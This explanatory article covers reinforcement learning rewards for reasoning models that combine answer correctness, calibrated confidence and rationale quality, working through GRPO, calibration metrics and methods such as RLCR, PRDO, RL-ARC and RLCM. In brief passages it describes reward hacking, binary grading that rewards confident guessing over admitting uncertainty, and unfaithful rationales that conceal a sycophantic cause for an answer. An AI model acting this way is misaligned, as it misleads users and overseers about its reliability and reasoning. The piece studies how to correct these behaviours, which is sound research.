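# Training language models with reinforcement learning on combined rewards for correctness, confidence and rationale quality

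## How reasoning models are trained by reward, and how confidence is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. In the simplest version, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. A combined reward also scores how well the model's confidence matches the chance that its answer is right, how well the written working supports the answer, or both.

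The added rewards for confidence and rationale quality matter because users see a model's confidence and rationale along with its answer, and an error is hard to notice when it comes with a fluent argument and high confidence. *CoRA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which explanations led people to rely more on a model's output, sometimes even when it was wrong.

### From sampled responses to a reward

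A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it computes. It therefore usually gives four different responses when asked the same question four times. Each response contains a rationale, which is the written reasoning, and an answer, which a checker can compare with the known solution.

The checker can be a simple rule. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model has to put its final answer to a maths problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule can verify it. A second reward, with equal weight, covers the formatting. The developers did not use a neural network to score reasoning tasks because they had found such scorers open to reward hacking during large-scale training, in which the model learns to raise its score without getting better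 at the task.

*Tulu 3* (2024) gave this approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the objective of the older reinforcement learning from human feedback, but replaces the reward model, a network that scores responses, with a function that verifies the answer. When the reward consists only of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the term "correctness-only training" is more exact.

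### The group-relative update

A list of scores does not yet say how to change the model. The common recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For one question $q$ the model produces a group of $G$ responses, $o_1$ to $o_G$, with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. Each response then receives an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the rest of its group:

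$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the group has four responses and only the first is right, giving rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for the right response and 0.0625 for each wrong one. These average 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. The right response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Software that divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5.) Dividing by the standard deviation causes no obvious problem here, but it has side effects when a reward has several parts.

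The update raises the following objective, in which $\theta$ stands for the model's weights:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1+\dots+L_G}{G}\right],\qquad L_i=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over questions and sampled groups, $L_i$ is the contribution of response $i$, and $T_i$ is its length in tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the model being updated assigns to token $t$ of response $i$, divided by the probability the model assigned to it when generating the response. A ratio above 1 means the token has become more likely. Because the ratio is multiplied by the advantage, training favors updates that make tokens of good responses more likely and tokens of bad responses less likely.

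The clipped ratio $\bar\rho_{i,t}$, the same ratio kept between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, limits how far this goes. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, for example, a token in a good response brings no further gain once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token in a bad response brings none once its ratio falls below 0.8. The last term, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference copy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 responses per question, set $\beta$ to 0.04 and made a single update per batch. The ratio is therefore still exactly 1 when the gradient is computed, so the clipping has no effect and the advantage alone determines the direction and size of the push from the reward.

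*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of these algorithms by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), notes that every token of a response carries the same advantage, whether it belongs to the rationale or to the answer. If all responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. According to the survey, Qwen 3 uses GRPO, while OLMo 3 and Magistral use versions of it without the drift penalty and discard groups in which all rewards are equal.

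PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older algorithm that the developers of Tulu 3 used, takes its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward and is typically about as large as the model itself. Leave-one-out methods subtract the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward and don't divide by the spread. In the group above, this gives advantages of 1 and −0.33.

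### Two kinds of confidence

The reward and the update described so far do not involve confidence, which can mean two quite different things for a language model.

Stated confidence is a number that the model writes as text, like the rest of its response, so the model can learn through training to write a different number. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model write its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of how uncertain the answer is, and a confidence between 0 and 1, in that order and each in its own marked field.

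Answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. The model computes it anyway, so no extra prompt is needed. For free-form answers, Damani and colleagues average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer field. For multiple-choice questions, Xiong and colleagues take the probabilities of all the option letters just before the model writes its choice, and divide the chosen letter's probability by their sum. If the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 (the remaining 0.20 lies on other tokens), the confidence in A is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

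The two need not agree. A model can write "0.6" after an answer whose tokens had a probability of 0.99.

### Accuracy, calibration and separation

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, regardless of confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same condition as $P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \text{confidence}=p)=p$, where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer and $Y$ is the true one.

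Take ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.9, of which six are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. All ten answers in the example fall into one bin, with accuracy 0.6 and confidence 0.9, so ECE is 0.30.

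The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with confidence 0.9, and six are right. The right answers contribute $(0.9-1)^2=0.01$ each and the wrong ones contribute $0.9^2=0.81$ each. The total is 3.30, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.33.

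AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Every pair in the example is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the value expected from random confidences.

The risk-coverage curve describes a system that answers only when its confidence is high enough and passes the other questions on, for instance to a person. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. When confidence is useful, risk falls as coverage shrinks. When all ten confidences are equal, they give no basis for choosing which answers to keep, so the expected risk stays at 0.40 at any coverage.

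If the model instead writes 0.6 on all ten answers, six of which are correct, its confidence matches its accuracy and ECE drops to zero. AUROC is still 0.5, because identical scores can't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Another model might write 0.8 on five of the answers, four of them right, and 0.4 on the other five, two of them right. Its ECE is also zero, but its AUROC is about 0.71 because it tends to give right answers higher confidence.

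| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Risk at half coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 on all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 on five, 0.4 on five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

ECE does not distinguish the second row from the third. AUROC misses calibration errors because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence in the third row leaves AUROC at 0.71 but raises ECE to 0.30. The Brier score reflects both poor calibration and poor ordering, so it is a good single measure, but it doesn't show which problem a model has.

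ECE and AUROC also diverge in practice. Damani and colleagues compared different sources of confidence for the answers of one model, which had 63% accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. A small classifier reading the model's internal state had an ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of only 0.55. The answer probability had a much worse ECE, 0.36, but a better AUROC, 0.72. Which is better depends on whether the user needs confidence values that match the actual accuracy or a way to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct.

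Brier scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. Xiong and colleagues define the score as above, but report 0.95 for a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on medical exam questions, with an accuracy of 52% and an ECE of 0.48. Given those figures, confidence must have been close to 1 throughout, so their definition would give a Brier score of about 0.48. The reported value fits an older form of the score, which sums the squared errors over all answer options and can reach 2.

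### Why a 0/1 reward favours guessing

The correctness reward does not depend on stated confidence. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, whether the model writes 0.9 or 0.1 beside it. In their correctness-only runs, Damani and colleagues trained the model with a response format that had no confidence field and asked for a confidence number only at evaluation.

Training does change answer probability directly. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. If the model gives A with probability $s$ and B otherwise, its expected reward is $0.6s+0.4(1-s)$, which is highest at $s=1$. The reward therefore moves the probability of A towards 1, while A's chance of being right stays at 0.6. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, does not have this effect, because its loss is lowest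 when probabilities match actual frequencies. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model is well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

Under 0/1 grading, answering "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess earns 1 if it happens to be right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates. Guessing is a sound strategy here because a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues also show that, under this grading, abstaining is never among the best responses, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer.

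GRPO trains the model toward this preference. If a group consists of one lucky guess, two wrong guesses and one "I don't know", the lucky guess gets an advantage of 1.73 and the admission gets −0.58, the same as the wrong guesses. Because an admission earns 0, the lowest possible reward, its advantage can never be positive. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold $t$ in the test and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t=0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 0.9. This corrects the incentive to bluff, but it trains only the decision to answer or abstain, not the confidence number a model reports.

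### Three goals that can come apart

A combined reward can encourage correct answers, calibrated confidence and rationales that support the answers, but a model that does well on two of these may still do poorly on the third.

Xiong and colleagues give an example in which only the rationale is wrong. Both an untrained model and one trained for correctness choose the right answer to a science question, the swallow, with near-perfect confidence, but both also claim that bats lay eggs. Correctness-only training cannot single out that claim, because if the response scores well, every token in it gets the same positive advantage, including those that make the false claim.

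Rationale support is how well the reasoning justifies the model's answer, whether or not the answer is correct, so a coherent argument from a false premise can score highly. In the same experiments, Ministral 3 8B got 65% of the medical questions right before any further training, with an ECE of 0.32. A second language model judged Ministral's rationales against written criteria, without seeing the correct answers, and gave them an average score of 0.95 out of 1. The judge may have been lenient, but a score that high when so many answers were wrong cannot stand in for correctness. It also doesn't show that the rationale produced the answer, as Xiong and colleagues acknowledge.

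A model can also be poorly calibrated even when its answers and reasoning are correct. If it solves every problem with sound reasoning but states a confidence of 0.6 each time, it has perfect accuracy and an ECE of 0.40. Conversely, a model that always states a confidence of 0.1 and is right one time in ten is perfectly calibrated, even though most of its answers are wrong.

A checker can mark one answer and a judge can score one rationale, but calibration cannot be measured from one response. The answer is either right or wrong, so it cannot show whether a stated confidence of 0.6 was correct. GRPO still needs a reward for each response. Proper scoring rules can provide one, because their expected score is best when the model reports the true probability.

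## Which confidence is trained, and against what target

A proper scoring rule works on any probability a model produces, so the designer of a combined reward has to choose which probability to score. It can be a number the model writes after its answer, the probability of the answer tokens, or an estimate taken from the reasoning. The designer also has to choose a target to score it against, which is usually whether the answer is correct, though some methods use other targets.

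### A number written after the answer

A program reads a model's stated confidence as a number from the confidence field of its response. RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), by Damani and colleagues, subtracts the squared error of this number from the correctness reward. The digits are sampled tokens, so the squared error has no derivative that training could use to lower 0.9 to 0.8. Training can only compare responses that contain different numbers. If two responses in a group give the same wrong answer, one with confidence 0.9 and the other with 0.4, the second gets a higher reward, and the update makes its tokens more likely.

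Models tend to state their confidence using only a few distinct numbers, which limits what this signal can express. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RLCR and found that most of its stated confidences were near zero, with a smaller spike around 0.5. The median was 0.01. A threshold on such numbers can only move in jumps. When Wang and colleagues used the confidence to decide when the model should stop reasoning, accuracy rose in steps as they raised the target.

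A model's stated confidence can also settle near its average accuracy. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* when they trained small Qwen3 models with an RLCR reward on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. The 0.6-billion-parameter model had an ECE of only 0.05, but its confidence ranked the answers poorly. Its area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate over all levels of coverage, was 0.64, while a random ordering would have given about 0.70, the model's overall error rate.

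### The probability of the answer

Answer probability can take any value between 0 and 1 and is a smooth function of the model's weights, so training can follow its gradient directly without depending on sampling a better number. Xiong and colleagues use this probability as the confidence part of CoRA's combined reward.

A model's confidence is easy to read from its token probabilities when the possible answers form a short list, as in a multiple-choice test, but harder to read when answers are free-form. C²GSPG, a method that Wang and colleagues ran for comparison, takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response. In a long response, a few uncertain tokens barely change this average. If all 1,000 tokens in a response have a probability of 0.99, the confidence is 0.990. If ten of them instead have a probability of 0.30, perhaps at the steps where the model chose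 its approach, the confidence falls only to 0.978. The confidences that Wang and colleagues measured for C²GSPG fit this pattern, falling in a narrow, high range with a median of 0.86.

Training on correctness alone pushes the probability of the preferred answer towards 1 whether or not the answer is reliable. Gao and colleagues found that after GRPO training, two Qwen3 models gave at least 0.99 confidence to 61–69% of their wrong answers on MMLU-Pro.

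Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides the model's raw option scores by a single constant fitted on separate questions. This makes all the probabilities less extreme and can lower average confidence to match average accuracy. It largely preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, so a model that was most confident in its wrong answers will still be most confident in them.

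### Scoring the answer distribution after each rationale

Post-Rationale Distribution Optimization (PRDO), the method that Gao and colleagues propose, trains the option probabilities with a proper score. For each question the model writes four rationales. After each one, the program reads the probabilities of the answer options at the point where the answer would come, and scales them to sum to 1. Call this list of probabilities $u$. The largest entry decides the answer and also serves as the confidence. If $y$ is the correct option, the score is

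$$J(u,y)=2u_y-\sum_k u_k^2$$

This is a form of the Brier score, turned round so that higher is better. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}J(u_i,y)+\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_t D_{i,t}$$

where $M=4$ is the number of rationales and $D_{i,t}$ measures how far the model's prediction for token $t$ of rationale $i$ has moved from that of the initial model. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.01.

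The score's gradient reaches the weights through the option probabilities. The rationale is treated as fixed text, and no reward makes one rationale more likely than another. But the same weights produce both the rationale and the answer, so training the answer distribution can still disturb the reasoning. The second term acts as an anchor to limit this. PRDO needs the correct answer to each question, but no rationales to imitate or confidence labels.

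The proper score is highest in expectation when the model reports the actual chances. Expected correctness is linear in $u$, so it is highest when all the probability is on the most likely option. Suppose two options have chances of 0.7 and 0.3. Reporting those chances gives an expected correctness of 0.58, while putting all the probability on the first option gives 0.70. The expected proper score is 0.58 for the first report and 0.40 for the second.

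Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a test question normally has one fixed right answer, so a model with unlimited capacity would maximize both objectives by putting probability 1 on it. The difference between the objectives matters because real models have limited capacity and training is short. Among questions that a model cannot yet tell apart, some of its preferred answers are right and some are wrong, and the proper score rewards it for remaining uncertain.

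PRDO also scores each rationale's distribution separately instead of scoring their average. Let $q$ be the options' chances of being right, $\bar u$ the average of the $M$ distributions, and $d_i$ the squared distance between $u_i$ and $\bar u$. The expected score of the average is then

$$J(\bar u,q)=\frac{J(u_1,q)+\dots+J(u_M,q)}{M}+\frac{d_1+\dots+d_M}{M}$$

The last term measures disagreement and raises the average's score. Suppose a question has two options, each right half the time. One rationale leads to total certainty in the first option and another to total certainty in the second. Each distribution has an expected score of 0, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an expected score of 0.5, the highest possible. Training on the average's score alone would therefore correct nothing, even though a user who receives one rationale sees complete certainty in an answer that is right only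 half the time.

### What PRDO changed on MMLU-Pro

Gao and colleagues compared PRDO with GRPO on four models of 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. Both methods used the same questions, 400 updates, four rationales per question and temperature scaling after training, with three training runs each. They also trained a third group of models to give the answer letter without a rationale, using another proper score, the logarithm of the probability of the right option.

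The table shows PRDO's result minus the comparison model's result on 1,000 test questions. Coverage is the largest share of questions a model can answer, starting with those it is most confident about, while keeping the error rate at or below 20%. The Brier score uses the older form, which sums over all answer options.

| Model | Brier score vs GRPO | AURC vs GRPO | Accuracy vs GRPO, points | Coverage vs GRPO, points | Coverage vs direct answers, points |
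|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.071 | −0.161 | +3.6 | +12.3 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.080 | −0.154 | +2.6 | +27.3 | +8.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −0.076 | −0.133 | +4.0 | +29.0 | +8.3 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | −0.068 | −0.106 | +4.1 | +38.2 | +11.6 |

The coverage gains over GRPO are large partly because GRPO's own coverage was almost zero. On the first three models it was between 0.2% and 0.5%, which means even its most confident answers contained too many errors. The gains over direct answering, a stronger baseline, are 3.0 to 11.6 points, and the smallest is not statistically significant. A proper score on the answer alone, without any reasoning, can therefore achieve much of the improvement over GRPO.

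Coverage in the table also depends on a threshold chosen using the test answers, which a deployed system wouldn't have. As a more practical check, Gao and colleagues chose thresholds on 1,000 separate questions, using a statistical bound meant to keep the error rate within 20% at least nine times in ten. This produced a usable threshold for PRDO in every run on the three larger models and in one of three runs on Qwen3-0.6B, but in none of the twelve runs for GRPO.

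In one of several controls on the two Qwen3 models, Gao and colleagues replaced the proper score with $2u_y-1$, which has the same direct gradient path but is linear, like a correctness reward. The proper score gave a better ranking than this linear reward in three of four combinations of model and task, with no detectable difference in accuracy. So the gain does not come merely from having a gradient through the answer probabilities.

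Another control scored the average of the four rationales' distributions instead of scoring each one separately. Separate scoring gave a better Brier score for a single rationale in three of the four combinations, and for the average in all four. The second result is surprising because the control trained the average directly.

The disagreement problem was clearest on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people each judged whether one sentence follows from another. The target was the distribution of human judgments, not a single right answer. With average scoring, different rationales for the same item led to widely different distributions, with a mean squared distance of 0.224 from their average. Separate scoring reduced that distance to about 0.003 and brought the distributions closer to the human judgments.

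Brier score and ranking showed no detectable difference whether the model learned from its own current rationales or from those of the frozen initial model. A second training stage that did reward the rationales, based on the score of the distribution that followed, also brought no detectable improvement. PRDO improves the confidence a model draws from its rationale, but these tests give no evidence that it improves the rationale itself.

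### Better ranking with fewer right answers

The second task in the same experiments was verification, in which the model decides whether a proposed answer to a grade-school maths problem is correct. On Qwen3-0.6B, PRDO lowered AURC by 0.093 compared with GRPO, but accuracy fell by 2.7 points. On Qwen3-1.7B, neither measure changed detectably.

Gao and colleagues then added two more training runs per method for the smaller model. Over five runs the accuracy loss was 2.0 points, but the runs varied enough that this could be chance. When they gave the same models verification problems from a different dataset, SVAMP, the loss was 4.0 points and appeared in all five runs. The ranking remained better on both datasets.

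The anchor may be part of the cause. Without it, accuracy on the original verification task rose by 3.8 points, although many more rationales ended without reaching the answer line. Continuing from PRDO with 400 updates of GRPO gave 83.0% accuracy, against 78.7% for 400 further updates of PRDO, and also improved the ranking. But it made the ranking on MMLU-Pro worse. Rewarding the reasoning seems to help when the model has to check a calculation but not when the task depends more on knowledge, though the evidence for a general rule is weak because it comes from two tasks and one small model.

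Some of these comparisons deserve more weight than others. Gao and colleagues set out the main ones, including coverage at 20% error, in an analysis plan before the final tests, but did not register it externally. They specified the comparison with RLCR only after seeing logs that contained its test results, so it is post hoc. The additional runs on the verification task, the runs without the anchor and the GRPO continuation on Qwen3-0.6B are exploratory follow-ups.

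The RLCR comparison favoured PRDO on MMLU-Pro and was mixed on verification. A planned comparison with CREDO was also mixed on verification. In CREDO, the model writes an analysis of its answer, and a program then reads the probabilities of the words "high" and "low" in a confidence field. Gao and colleagues did not tune CREDO, and in their verification runs its confidence jumped to nearly 1 within a few dozen updates, which left its calibration term almost no gradient. The result is therefore weak evidence against CREDO.

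### A second number for the reasoning

PRDO uses the rationale only as context for the answer. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also has the model rate its reasoning. The model writes two numbers between 0 and 1: an answer confidence $c_a$ and a reasoning confidence $c_r$, which is meant to express how accurate the reasoning was. The prompt asks the model to give both after it finishes reasoning. Because both are stated confidences, they affect the weights only through the reward, as does the single stated confidence in RLCR.

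With $z=1$ for a right answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=z-(z-c_a)^2-\begin{cases}0.4\,(c_a-c_r)^2 & \text{if } z=1\\[2pt] 0.15\,c_r^2 & \text{if } z=0\end{cases}$$

The first two terms are the RLCR reward. The extra penalty grows with the gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and with the reasoning confidence when the answer is wrong. A right answer with $c_a=0.9$ and $c_r=0.5$ earns $1-0.01-0.064=0.926$. A wrong answer with the same confidences earns $-0.81-0.0375$, or about −0.85.

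No part of this reward checks the reasoning. The only outside information is whether the answer was right, so a sound argument that ends in an arithmetic slip pushes reasoning confidence down, and a lucky guess pushes it up. The extra penalty also moves the best answer confidence away from the true probability. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest at about $c_a=0.57$ and $c_r=0.46$. The small downward shift in answer confidence helps a model that is overconfident to begin with.

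Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on six maths benchmarks and six others covering complex reasoning and factual questions. On maths, correctness-only training gave an accuracy of 56.9% and an ECE of 0.40, RLCR gave 54.8% and 0.22, and RL-ARC gave 56.5% and 0.18. On the other benchmarks, RL-ARC had an accuracy of 47.3% and an ECE of 0.16, compared with 46.0% and 0.20 for RLCR. Both methods had an AUROC of 0.54 on these benchmarks, barely better than chance.

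On the stronger Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC did improve the ordering, with an AUROC of 0.83 on maths compared with 0.76 for RLCR. Lee and Lee also tested Behavioral Calibration, which has the model express confidence throughout its reasoning and combines these statements into one value. On Qwen3-8B, Behavioral Calibration's ECE was close to RLCR's on maths, but outside maths it was 0.31, compared with 0.22 for RLCR and 0.17 for RL-ARC.

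RL-ARC could lower ECE by matching confidence to individual answers or by producing a better overall distribution of confidences. To separate the two, Lee and Lee ran a control in which they shuffled the model's confidences among its answers, which keeps the same set of numbers but breaks their link to particular answers. On maths, shuffling raised ECE only from 0.18 to 0.19, still below RLCR's 0.22, so most of the gain came from the better distribution. Outside maths, shuffling raised ECE from 0.16 to 0.19, almost back to RLCR's 0.20, so matching confidence to answers mattered more there.

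The two penalties have different effects. Outside maths, the wrong-answer penalty alone gave an ECE of 0.15, while the right-answer penalty alone gave an ECE of 0.21 but slightly higher accuracy. It is harder to tell how much of the accuracy advantage is real. Maths accuracy ranged from 54.1% to 57.6% across seven settings of the two weights, without a clear trend, and a 1.7-point difference between two methods is well within that range. One setting with moderate weights on both penalties did worse than RLCR.

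### Confidence at points along the reasoning

The confidence can also come from the model's internal state while it is still reasoning. In RLCM (Reinforcement Learning with Confidence Margin), Wang and colleagues cut a rationale at several points. At each cut $b$, a probe (a small two-layer network) reads the model's hidden state and outputs a confidence $C_b$.

To test what the model can already answer at that point, its reasoning is cut off and it gives four final answers. The probe is trained to predict $Y_b$, the share of these answers that are correct. Its cross-entropy loss is a proper scoring rule, and the gradient updates only the probe.

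The model itself receives a separate reward. Cuts with $Y_b\ge 0.5$ form the set $\mathcal{B}^+$ and the others form $\mathcal{B}^-$. The reward is

$$R=R_{\text{ans}}+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}^+|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{B}^+}C_b-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}^-|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{B}^-}C_b\right)$$

where $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Suppose two early cuts lead mostly to wrong answers and have confidences of 0.3 and 0.4, while two later cuts lead mostly to right answers and have confidences of 0.7 and 0.9. The margin is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, which adds 0.045 to the reward.

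Calibration has to come from the probe's own loss, because the margin is linear in the confidences. The margin is highest when every good cut has confidence 1 and every bad cut has confidence 0, whatever their actual success rates. It rewards the model for reasoning whose hidden states let the probe distinguish promising points from unpromising ones. When all the cuts in a rationale fall into one set, the other set's average counts as zero, and the bonus rewards high confidence on a good rationale or low confidence on a bad one.

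Wang and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, GRPO had an accuracy of 62.1% and an ECE of 0.130, while RLCM had 61.8% and 0.091. ECE was 0.189 for RLCR, measured from stated confidence, and 0.232 for C²GSPG, measured from sequence probability, so comparing these figures with RLCM's compares the confidence signals as much as the training methods. The comparison with GRPO is also somewhat uneven, because RLCM's probe was trained alongside the model, while GRPO's was added afterwards and trained on responses to only 80 problems.

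A fairer test uses the same probe and changes only the reward. The table gives the ECE of four versions, two that score confidence only at the end of the reasoning and two that score it at the cuts.

| Reward on the probe's confidence | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, at the end | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.317 |
| Margin, at the end | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.201 |
| Squared error, at the cuts | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.171 |
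| Margin, at the cuts (RLCM) | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.120 |

Most of the improvement comes from applying the squared error at the cuts instead of at the end. Replacing the squared error with the margin helps further on two benchmarks but hardly at all on AIME 2024. Accuracy was similar in three of the versions and about four points lower when the margin was applied only at the end.

RLCM's confidence was also useful for combining answers. When Wang and colleagues sampled several responses per question and weighted each response's vote by its confidence, RLCM's accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 73.3% for a plain majority vote. The same weighting raised GRPO's accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered RLCR's by 0.8 points.

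### What the confidence is scored against

RLCR, PRDO on ordinary test questions, and RL-ARC all score confidence against a single right/wrong outcome. This target is noisy but unbiased. Over many answers with a 60% chance of being right, the outcomes average 0.6, so a confidence of 0.6 gives the lowest average squared error.

Averaging several attempts reduces the noise. At a 60% success rate, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.49, while the share of right answers among four attempts, which RLCM uses, has a standard deviation of 0.24. This requires sampling three more answers at every cut. CREDO gets a similar effect without extra samples by using the midpoint between a response's own outcome and its group's accuracy as the target.

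Other targets do without the right answer altogether. One option is entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers to the same question spread:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of sampled responses that give answer $k$. If eight responses all agree, $H$ is zero and the target confidence is high. If they split evenly between two answers, $H$ is $\log 2$. Entropy has to be converted into a probability of being correct. A simple conversion, $1-H/\log 8$, gives 0.67 for the even split, but a response picked at random from those eight has at most a 50% chance of being correct, because at most one of the two answers can be right.

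A more direct target is consistency, the share of responses that agree with the answer given. A model trained on it learns to report how consistently it gives an answer, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be true. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in nine of ten responses. A confidence of 0.9 accurately reflects its internal certainty, but the factual target is 0 because the capital is Canberra. If the reward penalizes the squared error from each target equally, it is highest at a confidence of 0.45, which matches neither target.

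The conflict remains across many questions. Suppose a model gives the same answer to each question in a set nine times out of ten, and 60% of those answers are right. A confidence of 0.9 is then faithful to the model's internal certainty, while 0.6 is calibrated to the facts. One number can satisfy both targets only if consistency equals accuracy. Training only for correctness makes this less likely, because it concentrates probability on one answer and so raises consistency faster than accuracy.

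A model can also reach zero error on a consistency target by giving the same answer to a question every time and reporting a confidence of 1.0, even if the answer is wrong. The factual target is the right one for readers who have to decide whether to rely on an answer. A consistency target is useful more narrowly, for example to check whether a model's reported confidence matches its own behaviour, or as a substitute where no correct answers are available.

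A long answer such as a biography may contain ten claims of which eight are true, and a single confidence of 0.8 for the whole text does not help a reader find the two false ones. LoVeC (2025) therefore trains a confidence for each sentence. This requires judging whether each sentence is correct, because a single right/wrong mark for the whole biography cannot train sentence-level confidence.

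## Scoring the quality of the rationale

RL-ARC has a model rate its own reasoning, but its reward doesn't check that reasoning. A reward for good rationales needs a score from outside the model, and the designer first has to decide what makes a rationale good. A rationale can have valid steps, support the stated answer, give the reader enough to check that answer, and report what actually produced the answer. It can have some of these properties without the others, and most scorers measure only some of them.

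### Four properties of a rationale

A model is asked which planet has the shortest day. It writes that Jupiter rotates once in a little under 10 hours, that Saturn takes a little over 10, and that every other planet takes longer. It answers Jupiter.

The steps are valid, because the facts are true and the conclusion follows from them, and they support the answer. If the model wrote the same steps but answered Saturn, the steps would still be valid but would not support the answer. If it answered Jupiter but wrote that Jupiter turns once in six hours, faster than any other planet, the steps would support the answer but include a false fact.

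How complete a rationale must be depends on who reads it. The rationale "Jupiter spins fastest" is true and supports the answer, but it gives the reader nothing to check. A doctor may need to see why the model ruled out each competing diagnosis, while a program that marks exam answers needs no such explanation.

A rationale is faithful if it reflects what caused the answer. Suppose the user had added "I think it's Jupiter", and this model always answers with the planet the user names. If the user had named Saturn, the model would have answered Saturn and given a rationale for it. The rationale for Jupiter is valid and complete and supports the answer, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't mention the user's remark, which produced the answer.

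A judge can't detect this from the rationale alone, because a model that did compare the planets could have written the same text. Detecting it requires an experiment, such as changing the user's remark and sampling again. Cutting a rationale short, as Wang and colleagues do in RLCM, gives related evidence. If the model gives the same answer before the first step, it did not need the steps to reach it.

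Papers use these words differently. *Clinical-R1* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a medical model for "faithfulness", measured by counting correct medical claims that fit the patient's case. That measure is closer to validity, since a rationale can contain many such claims without reporting what produced the answer.

### Rules and step scores

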